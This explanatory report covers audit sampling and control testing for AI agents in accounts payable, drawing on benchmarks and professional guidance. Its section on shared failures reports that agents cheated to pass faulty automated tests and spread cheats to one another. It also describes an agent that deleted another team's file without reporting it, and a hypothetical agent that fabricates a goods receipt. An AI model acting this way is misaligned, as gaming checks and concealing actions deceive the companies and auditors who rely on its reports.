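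AS 2201 already has a sensible rule for replaced controls. If management replaces a control before year-end, and the new control has run long enough for the auditor to test it, the auditor does not have to test the old one for the ICFR opinion, but must still test it if its effectiveness matters to the financial statement audit. In case A, an auditor who knew about the update could apply this rule, so the ten good months would not dilute the result for the version in use on 31 December.

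Classifying the agent as a person is useful in practice because the auditor then takes an ordinary random sample, which is valid for a finished period however the agent works. If the auditor wrongly treats the agent as a fixed program, they may miss a serious fault. Treating a fixed program as a person is a less serious mistake, since it only means examining more invoices than necessary.

The comparison with people does not hold when a company splits duties between agents. If one agent prepares a reconciliation and another reviews it, and both run on the same model, they may misread a bank statement in the same way, so the company has much less protection than it would get from two clerks.

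### Do agents break the assumptions of Sarbanes-Oxley?

Alex Li, in a paper on autonomous agents in financial reporting, argues that the problem extends beyond the choice of test to the assumptions behind sections 302 and 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley. Li identifies six structural gaps between those assumptions and the properties of agents. The assumptions include that humans design, operate and monitor the controls, that the company can identify who operated them, and that control activities are "deterministic, observable, and reproducible". Section 302 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' reports. Li's main conclusion is that a chief executive who cannot evaluate how an agent makes decisions has a weaker basis for certifying that the company has reasonable assurance.

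The claim that control testing depends on determinism seems too strong. Clerks are not deterministic, and the PCAOB describes internal control as subject to "lapses in judgment and breakdowns resulting from human failures". Only the test of one and baseline reuse depend on a control that behaves the same way each time.

Another version of Li's paper replaces determinism with the assumption that auditors can reconstruct the evidence. This is a better objection, because if nobody recorded which purchase order the agent retrieved, nobody can repeat the match, whatever the sample size. COSO's answer is to keep enough information for an investigation or audit, such as logs of prompts and outputs, the model version, its parameters and any plugins. These logs let an auditor check what the agent did, but not why the model produced that output.

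Not knowing why an AI agent acted as it did may not weaken the chief executive's certification. A chief executive cannot observe a clerk's reasoning either, and relies on evidence that the clerk's work is usually right. Unlike an agent, though, a clerk can usually explain an error in a way that helps the company predict the next one.

### What professional bodies advise

FEI takes a similar view in the framework it published in June 2026. Accounting leaders from large public companies wrote it, with input from academics. It recommends validating an AI system's outcomes rather than auditing its inner workings, in four ways: review by people, tests against known answers, comparison with a second model, and monitoring of the output data. COSO lists the same four and adds independent validation by a third party. FEI's announcement of the full framework, which costs $195, also mentions guidance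 on deciding which AI systems fall under Sarbanes-Oxley and on resolving outliers, but the announcement gives no sample sizes.

COSO is more specific about when the stricter requirements apply. Under its working definition, a company relies on AI when management depends on an AI system's outputs as part of the evidence that an ICFR control works. In COSO's example, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. A company that relies on AI in this way should document the prompt, configuration and model version, have a "clear sampling rationale", resolve exceptions and keep sufficient evidence. Without such reliance, COSO says the expectations for evidence may be lower.

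The boundary between reliance and non-reliance is doubtful. COSO's example of non-reliance is a control owner (the employee responsible for a control) who repeats the AI's matches on "all or a sample of items" and documents the review. If the owner repeats every match, the company doesn't need to trust the AI. But if the owner repeats only 60 of 120,000 matches in a year, the company pays the other 119,940 invoices based on the agent's output, which is reliance in the ordinary sense. A company that treats this as non-reliance could accept weaker evidence where it depends on the agent most.

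COSO lets management decide what the sampling rationale contains. For the invoice agent, a useful rationale would record the usual attribute sampling choices and state which configuration of the agent the sample covers, because a sample that spans two model versions averages their results.

One form of human review that COSO describes is "risk-based sampling of exceptions". If exceptions are the invoices that the agent referred to a person, the sample cannot contain an invoice that the agent wrongly approved. COSO warns that generative AI can be "confidently wrong". In case B, the agent might approve most of the foreign-currency invoices it misreads. A reviewer who saw only referrals would never see those invoices, so the company needs to sample approvals as well.

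COSO also suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may need to evolve because generative AI is probabilistic. Companies would set tolerances for several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage and bias, instead of a single pass or fail. This is partly familiar to auditors, who have long accepted controls with a tolerable rate of deviations. An invoice that the agent should have blocked is still a deviation, even if the company expected some deviations. Separate tolerances could be useful if companies set them for different kinds of transaction. The agent in case B would meet a single accuracy tolerance of 95% but fail a separate one for foreign-currency invoices.

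The AICPA published a practice aid for auditors in October 2026. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), it covers how AI differs from standard automation and how that difference may affect the auditor's risk assessment. The AICPA also advises auditors to find out early in the audit how much the company relies on AI. It plans to add more detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI, so the practice aid is still incomplete on whether to test one item or sixty.

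*AI for ICFR*, from the accounting firm Crowe, bases the choice of test on what people do. If a person reviews and approves each output before use, the review is the primary control and the AI is only a tool, so the auditor looks for the reviewer's sign-off or repeats the work. If people step in only when the agent crosses a threshold or raises an exception, the automated process is itself part of the control, and the company may need general IT controls over it. This distinction is helpful, but it works only if the reviewer actually checks each output, and someone who approves 500 matches an hour provides little control.

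Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* calls for management and auditors to move from assurance at a single point in time to continuous monitoring, using measures such as how often people override the AI. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) stresses that the risks grow when agents coordinate several steps. Simple arithmetic supports this. If an agent gets each of four invoice-processing steps right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, about 3.9% of invoices will contain at least one error. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function*, from the consultancy Uniqus, concludes that companies should qualify the whole workflow, not only the model, before using it.

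None of this advice binds auditors as the PCAOB's standards do. Deloitte says that even COSO's publication works best as an addition to COSO's 2013 framework, "not as a prescriptive rulebook". The PCAOB's standards have no separate test for AI agents. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reported that Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, said in November 2025 that the PCAOB had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear guidance on using AI. According to CalCPA, California's society of accountants, the PCAOB has since requested public comment, and older standards still largely govern AI tools in auditing.

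An auditor who wants a number therefore still has to use the general guides to sampling, such as the PCAOB's example of 60 items.

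## How often AI agents fail at financial work, and in what patterns

Those guides don't give the auditor one number, the expected deviation rate. For a clerk, the auditor can start from last year's audit, but a newly installed agent has no such history, so the auditor might look at published tests of AI on financial work. These tests show the pattern of failures quite well but are much less useful for estimating the rate, which ranges from about 4% to over 90% depending on how hard the tasks are and what counts as a failure.

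### The same tasks fail repeatedly

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Huang, Babu and colleagues' *FinancialAuditBench* (September 2026). They created six fictional companies in manufacturing and staffing, with an average of 179 files each, including ledgers, invoices and bank confirmations. Each of the 45 tasks gave an agent a company's files, an audit plan and a blank workpaper to complete. A workpaper is the spreadsheet where auditors record what they tested and concluded. Eleven models attempted each task eight times, for a total of 3,960 attempts. Each workpaper had a marking scheme of about ten checks, which certified accountants had revised, and an attempt passed only if it met every check that applied.

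The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69.17% of its attempts, but it passed all eight attempts on only 44.44% of the tasks. The second figure is its pass^8 score. Pass^k is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all k attempts, while pass@k is the share on which it succeeds in at least one.

Some tasks are easy for Opus 5.5 and others are nearly impossible, so the drop from 69% to 44% is much smaller than it would be if failures were random. If every task had the same 69.17% chance of success and attempts were independent, the model would pass all eight attempts on about 5% of tasks (0.6917^8), or two or three of the 45. It did so on 20. It also failed all eight attempts on six tasks, which would be very unlikely if failures were random.

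The table shows this for five of the models. The task counts follow from the percentages that Huang and colleagues published.

| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks passed all eight times | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks failed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 20 | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 14 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 6 | 28 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0 | 26 | 19 |
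| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 8 | 12 | 25 |

Opus 5.5 failed 111 of its 360 attempts (31%), and 48 of those failures came from six tasks. Its pass^2, the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed, is 60%, so the chance that both fail is 1 − 2 × 0.69 + 0.60, or about 22%. Dividing that by the 31% chance of a single failure gives about a 70% chance that the model will fail a task again after failing it once.

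Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average, so an overall error rate would not distinguish them, but a company would have to manage them differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed eight tasks every time and failed 25 every time. If a company could work out which kinds of task fall into each group, it could leave the first group to the agent and send the second to a person. Kimi K3 failed every task at least once, so the company could not safely leave any group of tasks to it.

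The results also differ greatly between areas of the audit. Averaged over the eleven models, 95% of attempts passed when checking that a list of journal entries was complete, and 68% passed on accounts payable. Only 8% passed on revenue and 4% on accounts receivable, the money that customers owe. Task length may be part of the reason, since the three areas with the lowest pass rates are also the three that auditors estimated would take longest by hand, at six to twelve hours. Each area includes at most six workpapers, one per company, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between 4% and 95% is too wide for the small sample alone to explain. Case B assumes the same kind of context-dependent error for foreign-currency invoices.

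The models were tested on audit workpapers, which take an auditor hours, rather than on live controls such as invoice matching, which takes a clerk a minute or two per invoice. The marking excluded any part of a workpaper affected by missing or inconsistent files, which made the tasks easier than real work in some ways. But the results also understate what agents can do, because ten of the eleven models ran at a medium effort setting, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The 31% failure rate is therefore not a sound planning estimate for an invoice agent. The concentration of failures in particular tasks is more likely to appear in other work, since it occurred with all eleven models.

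### What counts as one item

The 31% failure rate is high partly because a single wrong answer fails a whole workpaper. Opus 5.5 met an average of 95.84% of the checks per attempt. If a workpaper had ten checks and each independently had a 95.84% chance of passing, all ten would pass 65% of the time (0.9584^10), which is close to the 69% pass rate that Huang and colleagues observed.

The same arithmetic applies to a control. Suppose an agent gets 4% of its matches wrong, with each error independent of the others, and each monthly reconciliation contains 100 matches. Fewer than 2% of the reconciliations will be entirely correct. An auditor will therefore find a deviation rate of 4% if the item tested is a match, but 98% if it is a whole reconciliation.

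For invoices, the 4% is the better comparison, though still a rough one. That rate would also be awkward for the auditor, because an agent with a true deviation rate of 4.2% is just within a tolerable rate of 5%, but only about 8% of random samples of 60 of its invoices would contain no deviations.

Other tests give very different rates, mostly because their tasks differ. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end bookkeeping tasks in ten fictional companies, running each model eight times per task. The tasks included reconciling accounts and posting supplier bills, which are closer to a finance department's daily work than audit workpapers are. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the marking criteria and got everything right in 9.5% of attempts. No model had a pass^8 above 2.6%, and 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any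 model.

This looks alarming beside the results from FinancialAuditBench, but Benchek and colleagues chose the tasks for being hard. Leading models scored so well on the original 599 candidates that it was hard to tell them apart, so the researchers kept the companies with the hardest tasks. That makes sense for ranking models, but an auditor who planned for a 44% error rate on ordinary invoices would be assuming that every invoice is as hard as the hardest ones. The researchers also left out work in several currencies, so their results can't show whether current models have the fault in case B.

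Models score higher on shorter exercises. DualEntry, a company that sells accounting software, put 101 questions to general-purpose models, including 13 on accounts payable and 12 on bank reconciliation. The best of 19 models scored 77.3% in an early round, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry has a commercial interest in showing that such models need more software around them. *Finch* (2026) used 172 workflows built from the untidy spreadsheets of real businesses, and GPT 5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of them under human grading. That model dates from late 2025, so the figure is now better evidence that messy files cause trouble than of the current pass rate.

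### Errors that look like finished work

For a control, it also matters whether an agent's errors are visible. Auditors working with Huang and colleagues compared the agents' workpapers with correct ones and found several recurring faults. The most worrying for an invoice control is that agents tended not to leave items unresolved. One procedure called for transactions from after the year-end, which the files didn't contain. Agents documented work on current-year transactions instead of recording that the procedure was impossible. An invoice agent that did the same would approve an invoice with no goods receipt instead of referring it to a person.

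Agents also stopped searching too early. In one case, an agent found that a summary of shipments around the year-end lacked the necessary detail and concluded that the detail was unavailable, although the full shipping log contained it. Others relied on a company-prepared report of cash receipts when they should have used the bank statement.

Benchek and colleagues found much the same in bookkeeping. They classified 74 failures by the three best models, and attributed between 59% and 79% of each model's failures to reasoning and none to tool use. The models usually found the right documents but applied the wrong rule to them. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

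The $15,000 was the correct balance, so the amount alone would not reveal that error. An auditor would still call it a deviation, because nobody with authority had released the money. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of banking tasks for agents, tests for failures like this, in which the total balance is correct but the agent has broken a rule about approvals or about who is entitled to the money.

The reverse also happens. *FinBalance* (2026) tested whether models could build accounts from many source documents. In 45 cases, a Gemini model's journal entries added up to the correct balance sheet, but the balance sheet it reported was wrong. A sample of the entries would have shown no errors. When a program showed the model how its balance sheet differed from its own entries and let it revise once, the model corrected 84.4% of these cases. Picking the best of three drafts corrected only 28.9%, which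 again suggests that a model that fails once will tend to fail on the next attempt.

### Errors that accumulate over months

In all these tests, each attempt starts from a clean set of files, but a live agent often starts from its own earlier work, because January's closing balances are February's opening balances.

In 2025, the New York research company Penrose used a benchmark called AccountingBench to test whether AI models could close the books of a real business, as Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes. Penrose used a year of data from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' balances with a certified accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's figures. Penrose's researchers, quoted in the Australian trade outlet ifa, said the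 balances were more than 15% out later in the year and attributed this to "compounding errors".

This was one company, and the models are now more than a year old. Current models would probably stay accurate for longer. But the way the errors grew doesn't depend on a particular model. If an agent matches a payment to the wrong supplier in January, both suppliers' balances are wrong in February, and the agent may then try to correct them with another wrong entry.

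Errors can also accumulate within a single job. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an accounts-payable agent working through an export of 20,000 invoice lines. If the agent drops one invoice or loses its place, it may apply every later decision to the wrong record. One slip near line 5,000 could then cause 15,000 deviations, while the first quarter of the file looked perfect. As both examples show, a low error rate early in a period gives an auditor weak evidence about the rest of it.

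### What can change an agent's error rate

Case A supposes that a vendor's update makes an agent worse, and some evidence suggests this can happen. In DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2%, Opus 4.8 scored 75.3% and Opus 5 scored 72.3% on the same questions. The gap between the first and the last is only eight questions out of 101, and chance may explain some of it. It is also far smaller than the jump from 0.5% to 12% in case A. Still, a company can't assume that a newer version will do the company's work better.

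There is stronger evidence that settings affect the failure rate, even when the model stays the same. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at five levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. It passed 23.61% of attempts at the lowest level, at an average cost of $1.32 each, and 71.11% at the highest, at $8.27 each. A company that lowered the effort to save money could more than double the failure rate, and a record of the model version would not show the change.

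Spending limits can have an even larger effect. When Benchek and colleagues capped what a model could spend on each task, Claude Fable 5 met 55.2% of the criteria with a $50 limit and 11.8% with a $1 limit. Muse Spark 1.1, a much cheaper model, lost less than five percentage points over the same range. An auditor checking whether an agent has changed since the last test should ask about effort settings and budgets as well as the model and the prompt.

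Results can also change unintentionally because of a fault in the vendor's service. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) recount in *LLM Output Drift* that Anthropic reported random anomalies in Claude's output in September 2025. The cause was an error in the software that picks each piece of text, and it affected only certain sizes of batch (a group of customers' requests that a server handles together). A company affected by such a fault would see scattered errors rather than a clear change on one date.

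Khatchadourian and Franco at IBM use "output drift" to mean differences between a model's outputs when it repeats the same task, rather than a change over time. They gave five models the same financial tasks 16 times under each set of conditions, 480 runs in all, and counted how often the outputs were identical. With the randomness setting at zero, two small models gave identical answers every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so 12.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 36%).

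Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated work better, but their results don't fully support this. Their main measure treats any difference in wording as an inconsistency, even when the figures match. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, as a pinned model might in case B. Their paper cites earlier work by Baldwin and colleagues, who found that accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs even with the randomness setting at zero.

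None of this measures how much one service's error rate changes from month to month. Measuring that would require running the same tasks through the same service every few weeks and marking the answers. Huang and colleagues and Benchek and colleagues repeated each task eight times to see how attempts differ, but didn't track a service over the year. Their results show that an agent's error rate can change a great deal, but an auditor can't use them to estimate how often such a change will happen or how large it will usually be.

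### Failures that several agents share

A company may run many agents at once, and their failures may have a common cause, most obviously that they use the same model. Benchek and colleagues found that models from different companies also sometimes make the same mistake. When a property company took on a new tenant, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of the new lease as the total for the whole business. On another task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both took a cost figure from the same wrong source. The low pass rates on accounts receivable in FinancialAuditBench, averaged over eleven models, also suggest that models share weaknesses. Dividing invoices between agents from two AI vendors may therefore spread the risk less than a company would expect.

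Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on cheating, meaning breaking the rules to get work past an automated check. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, so no honest solution could pass it. An agent could submit honest code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat to pass, which its instructions forbade.

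When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams with a shared record of teammates' submissions, 94% of agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

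Something similar could happen in accounts payable. An invoice might fail the three-way match because the warehouse never recorded the delivery. One agent could enter a goods receipt itself, and the payment system would then accept the invoice. Other agents, which can read the log of cleared exceptions, might start doing the same. In that case, a trial of one agent working alone could greatly understate a team's error rate.

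Vaid's experiments don't establish that this would happen. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The effect also depended on the model and didn't always last. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, its cheating rate was 39%, not far above the 32% among agents with no such history. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks of 256 cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

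Cheating rates also differ widely between models in other tests. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%. It also describes an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a file another team was still using, and didn't report it.

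A vendor could more than double the measured cheating rate by switching between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. It might regard the switch as minor, because both models come from the same company and Gray Swan's reports on them are dated six days apart. The averages may also hide a pattern. An agent that cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8.0%, the same as one that cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. The difference matters to an auditor because a company can block two known situations far more easily than an occasional lapse in all 25.

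### Agents in use, and people doing the same work

There appears to be little public data on the errors AI agents make in live finance departments. Descriptions of these agents tend to focus on time saved. For example, *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes a catalogue of agents for the financial close. It credits one with reducing manual matching effort by 80% and another with resolving exceptions 90% faster, but neither figure measures how often the agents made mistakes.

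Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public user reports of agents misbehaving in all kinds of work, from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident, so an auditor can't calculate an error rate from the reports.

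It would also help to know how often people make mistakes on comparable work, since a 4% error rate in an agent would be worse than a 1% rate among clerks but better than a 6% rate. Huang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for auditors, because too few completed the workpapers and their experience varied. Benchek and colleagues offer a rough comparison. They had independent experts solve 20 of the tasks from scratch, and the experts' answers differed from the official ones on 3 of 276 criteria, or 1.1%. The best model missed 43.6% of the criteria across the full set of tasks.

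That comparison probably overstates how well people do. It was meant to find flaws in the tasks, and the people were experts who each had one problem to think about. A clerk with several hundred invoices to clear by month-end is likely to do worse than 1.1%. Agents are also much faster. Auditors estimated that each workpaper in FinancialAuditBench would take a person two to twelve hours, depending on the area, while the agents typically took seven to twelve minutes, which leaves a lot of time for someone to check the result.

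The company's own records are likely to be more useful for planning a sample than any of these benchmarks. If payables staff log every correction they make to the agent's work, with the date, invoice type and agent configuration, the auditor can estimate how often the agent fails and in what patterns. The log has to cover the invoices the agent approved as well as those it referred to a person.

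## Drawing the sample when errors depend on date or type of transaction

A random sample from a complete list measures the average deviation rate over a finished period, even if the agent's behavior changed during it, so the hard part is deciding which average to measure. After setting an expected deviation rate, the auditor has to choose the period, check that the list of the agent's work is complete, decide whether to split the items into groups, and choose how to pick them. An auditor who makes the usual choices will often pass the agents in cases A and B, even if the arithmetic is correct.

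### The period the conclusion covers

The external auditor usually wants a control test to support one conclusion about 31 December, for the ICFR opinion, and another about the whole period of reliance, for the financial statement audit. The auditor chooses that period and can also choose not to rely on the match at all.

One sample from the whole year supports both conclusions if the error rate barely changes, but not in case A, where the vendor's update on 1 November raises the rate from 0.5% to 12%.

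| Period | Deviation rate | What is true of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 2.4% | On average, it is within the 5% tolerable rate |
| January to October | 0.5% | The auditor could rely on it for these months |
| November and December | 12% | The auditor could not rely on it, and it is failing on 31 December |

An auditor who tests a random sample of 60 invoices from the whole year will pass this agent 23% of the time if they accept no deviations, and 57% of the time if they accept at most one. Passing the agent is correct for the year's average but wrong for 31 December, while failing it is wrong for the average and correct for 31 December only by luck.

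To rely on the match for the whole year, the auditor also needs evidence that it worked throughout, which an average error rate below 5% doesn't provide. In case A, the sensible course is to rely on the match until the end of October and do more substantive testing of November and December. The extra testing matters for the balance sheet because most of what a company owes its suppliers at year-end comes from recent invoices.

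The PCAOB advises auditors that testing over a longer period provides more evidence, and so does testing closer to the year-end. These two pieces of advice conflict in case A because the agent changed in November, so a longer period mostly adds invoices that a different model handled.

A change very late in the year raises another problem. If the vendor had updated the model on 20 December, the new version would have processed nearly 4,000 invoices by year-end, but a sample of 60 from the whole year would include only about two of them. The auditor could draw 60 from those twelve days alone, but even that might not be enough, because the period could leave out whole types of invoices, such as those from a supplier that bills in the first week of the month. The PCAOB sets no minimum number of days, so the auditor has to judge whether the new version has processed a normal range of invoices.

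### Testing early and rolling forward

Auditors often do most of their control testing before the year-end. In case A, a random sample of 60 invoices from January to September has a 74% chance of being clean. A clean result is correct, since the agent worked well in those months. The auditor then needs roll-forward work, which extends an interim conclusion to the year-end.

Under AS 2201, the extra evidence an auditor needs after interim testing depends on four factors: the control, including its risks and interim test results; how sufficient the interim evidence was; how long the remaining period is; and whether the company's controls may have changed significantly since the interim date. If these factors indicate a low risk that the control has stopped working, asking people at the company may be enough.

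An auditor who hasn't heard about the update could easily reach that point in case A. The interim sample was clean and only three months remain. The auditor asks the payables manager whether anything has changed, and the manager honestly answers no.

The rules are stricter once somebody knows of a change. In the financial statement audit, the PCAOB tells auditors to obtain evidence about any control that has changed significantly since the interim date. The AUASB, which sets Australia's auditing standards, goes a little further and always requires evidence about significant changes after interim testing. For an agent, that evidence should come from records, such as the model version logged for each invoice since September, because the payables staff may not know which model they are using.

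Sometimes the company can't get those records. KPMG warns that when a vendor builds agents into its ERP system, the company may be unable to see or control important aspects of the model. When a company outsources part of its accounting, its auditor often uses a SOC 1 report, in which the provider describes its controls and another auditor tests them and gives an opinion on the description. KPMG cautions that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover all of an agent's risks. The PCAOB asks auditors to compare the period such a report covers with the date of management's assessment. A report on the vendor's controls up to 30 September contains no evidence about an update in November.

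If the auditor can't rule out a change, the remaining option is to test more invoices. The table shows the chance that each sample in case A contains no deviations, which would leave the failure undetected.

| Invoices tested | Chance of no deviations |
|---|---|
| 60 from January to September | 74% |
| 5 from October to December | 65% |
| 5 from November and December | 53% |
| 24 from October to December | 13% |
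| 24 from November and December | 5% |

Five follow-up items are too few here. Even if all five come from after the update, at a 12% failure rate there is a more than 50% chance that none of them is a failure. An auditor who doesn't know the date of the update will probably spread the five items over the whole remaining period, and the good invoices from October make it even more likely that the sample contains no failures.

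Twenty-four items from November and December would very probably reveal the failure. But if all 24 were clean, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 12%. To conclude that the rate was below the usual 5% for the agent as it stood at year-end, the auditor needs 59 clean items from the new version. A significant change to an agent therefore calls for a full new sample rather than a few items added to the old one.

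### Whether the list is complete

The agent's own log is the obvious list to sample its work from. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, requires an auditor who uses information the company produced to test that information's accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them.

This check needs more care for an agent than for paper vouchers, because one fault can cause both a bad decision and a missing record. Suppose the agent's connection sometimes drops after it has approved an invoice but before it has written to the log or checked the goods receipt. If this happened 6,000 times in a year, the true deviation rate would be at least 5%, but no sample from the log, however large, could include any of those invoices.

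The auditor can avoid this by drawing the sample from a list that the agent didn't write, such as the bank's record of outgoing payments, and then looking up each payment in the log. Comparing daily totals in the two records is also quick, and a gap on a single day helps show when something went wrong. The bank's record won't include invoices that the agent received and lost, so the auditor needs to test for those separately, starting from the inbox where invoices arrive or from suppliers' statements.

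The log should record the dates and invoice types the auditor needs to group transactions, along with the model version, prompts and approvals listed in Deloitte's summary of COSO's advice.

A sample selected using the agent's own description of invoices can miss its errors. Suppose the fault in case B is that the agent records 1,440 of the 2,400 foreign-currency invoices as dollar invoices. If the auditor asks for every invoice that the agent recorded in a foreign currency, the list will contain only the 960 it recorded correctly, and any sample from it will contain no errors. The auditor should instead take the currency from the purchase order or the supplier's record, provided the agent can't edit them.

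### Sampling a risky type separately

In case B, the agent mishandles 1.4% of invoices overall, and a random sample of 60 invoices contains no deviations 43% of the time. On average, only 1.2 of the 60 are in a foreign currency, and 30% of samples include no foreign-currency invoices.

A larger random sample would not change the result. With 600 invoices, the auditor would expect about eight deviations and could correctly conclude with 95% confidence that the overall rate was below about 2.4%, comfortably within the tolerable rate. The agent would pass more convincingly than before, although it mishandles $7.2 million of foreign-currency invoices. The eight deviations might alert the auditor to the pattern, since about seven would probably be in a foreign currency. With 60 items, the chance of finding two or more deviations to compare is only 20%.

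Ten invoices drawn at random from the foreign-currency group would almost certainly reveal the failure. The agent gets 60% of that group wrong, so about six of the ten would contain deviations, and the chance that all ten are clean is 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000.

Auditors call this stratification, which means dividing the population into groups (strata) and sampling each one. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's version of the international standard, allows auditors to project a stratum's result only to the items in that stratum. An auditor who found no errors in ten foreign-currency invoices therefore couldn't conclude anything about dollar invoices. Even for foreign-currency invoices, the result would be fairly weak evidence, because it would rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

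The auditor also has to select items randomly within the group. Under AS 1105, an auditor may pick particular items because they are large, unusual or risky, but this is not sampling, and the auditor can't project the result to the rest. Checking the ten largest foreign-currency invoices would not measure the group's error rate, though it might be worthwhile because of the money involved. If a group is very small, say twelve invoices in yen, the auditor can test them all.

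### What grouping costs

An auditor could group an agent's invoices by model version, prompt version and type of transaction. Suppose the company edited the prompt on 1 April and 1 July, and the vendor replaced the model on 1 November. The agent would have had four configurations during the year. Splitting the invoices from each configuration into dollar and foreign-currency invoices gives eight groups.

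Population size has little effect on the sample needed, so each group needs about 59 items, all free of errors, to support the conclusion at 95% confidence that its error rate is no more than 5%. A group of only a few hundred invoices needs slightly fewer. Testing eight groups separately therefore takes about 470 items, instead of the 59 needed to test them as a single population.

Testing each group separately also makes a good agent more likely to fail. Suppose the agent mishandles only 0.5% of invoices in every group. The chance that all 470 or so sampled items are clean is about 9%, so at least one group would fail a no-deviations rule about 91% of the time. The auditor could allow a deviation or two in each group, but every sample would then have to be even larger.

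So the auditor should separate only the groups that need their own conclusions. GAO's manual has a test for companies with several locations that works just as well for several configurations. Under this test, the auditor considers how uniform the controls are, whether local staff can change them significantly, how much central oversight there is, and whether each location might need a separate conclusion. Locations that belong to one overall control system can share a sample. By the same reasoning, an auditor could pool two prompt versions that differ only in how the agent words its emails to suppliers. A new model can affect every step of the match, so it should ordinarily have its own group.

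IAASA describes stratification as a way to reduce sample sizes. It does reduce them when the auditor wants one conclusion about the whole population and the items within each group are alike, but in control testing the reduction is small. If the auditor in case A samples each period in proportion to its number of invoices, taking 50 from January to October and 10 from November and December, the chance of a clean sample falls from 23% to 22%.

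Splitting the 60 evenly between the two periods has a much larger effect, reducing the chance of a clean sample to about 2%. But the auditor then has to weight each period's result by its share of the invoices to estimate the deviation rate for the year. The even split also weakens the usual guarantee for the year. If 5% of the year's invoices contained deviations, all from before November, the even split would miss them 16% of the time, compared with about 5% for an ordinary random sample.

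Combining the two approaches requires fewer invoices. The auditor draws 60 invoices at random from the whole year, about ten of which will date from November and December, then adds random invoices until the sample contains 24 from those two months and ten in foreign currency. This takes about 83 invoices and has at least a 95% chance of revealing the fault in either case. The auditor has to fix the targets before seeing any results, and should use only the original 60 to estimate the year's average error rate. Raising both targets to 59, so that finding no errors would support a rate of at most 5% in each group, brings the total to about 165.

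This plan works only if the auditor knows that the model changed on 1 November. An auditor who can't see the model version can group transactions by calendar month instead, or divide the period more finely by sampling each week.

### Types that nobody thought to separate

Grouping works for foreign-currency invoices because somebody suspected the agent would get them wrong. Suppose the agent instead misreads two-page invoices, taking the subtotal at the foot of page one as the total. An auditor who grouped the invoices by model, prompt and currency would find nothing unusual in any group, and would have to rely on chance to sample enough two-page invoices to detect the problem.

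The number of random items needed depends on how common the transaction type is and how often the agent gets it wrong. If the type makes up 2% of invoices and the agent mishandles 60% of them, these errors affect 1.2% of all invoices, and the auditor needs 249 random items for a 95% chance of drawing at least one error. If the type makes up 0.5% of invoices, the auditor needs 998 items at the same error rate.

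Auditors can miss whole types of transaction even when people run the controls. According to Protiviti's *PCAOB Issues Staff Update and Preview of 2019 Inspection Observations*, a consultancy's summary of the regulator's findings, some auditors had tested controls that covered only one of a company's several revenue streams. Those auditors could have found the other streams by asking, but a type that matters only because of how a model reads a page is harder to find.

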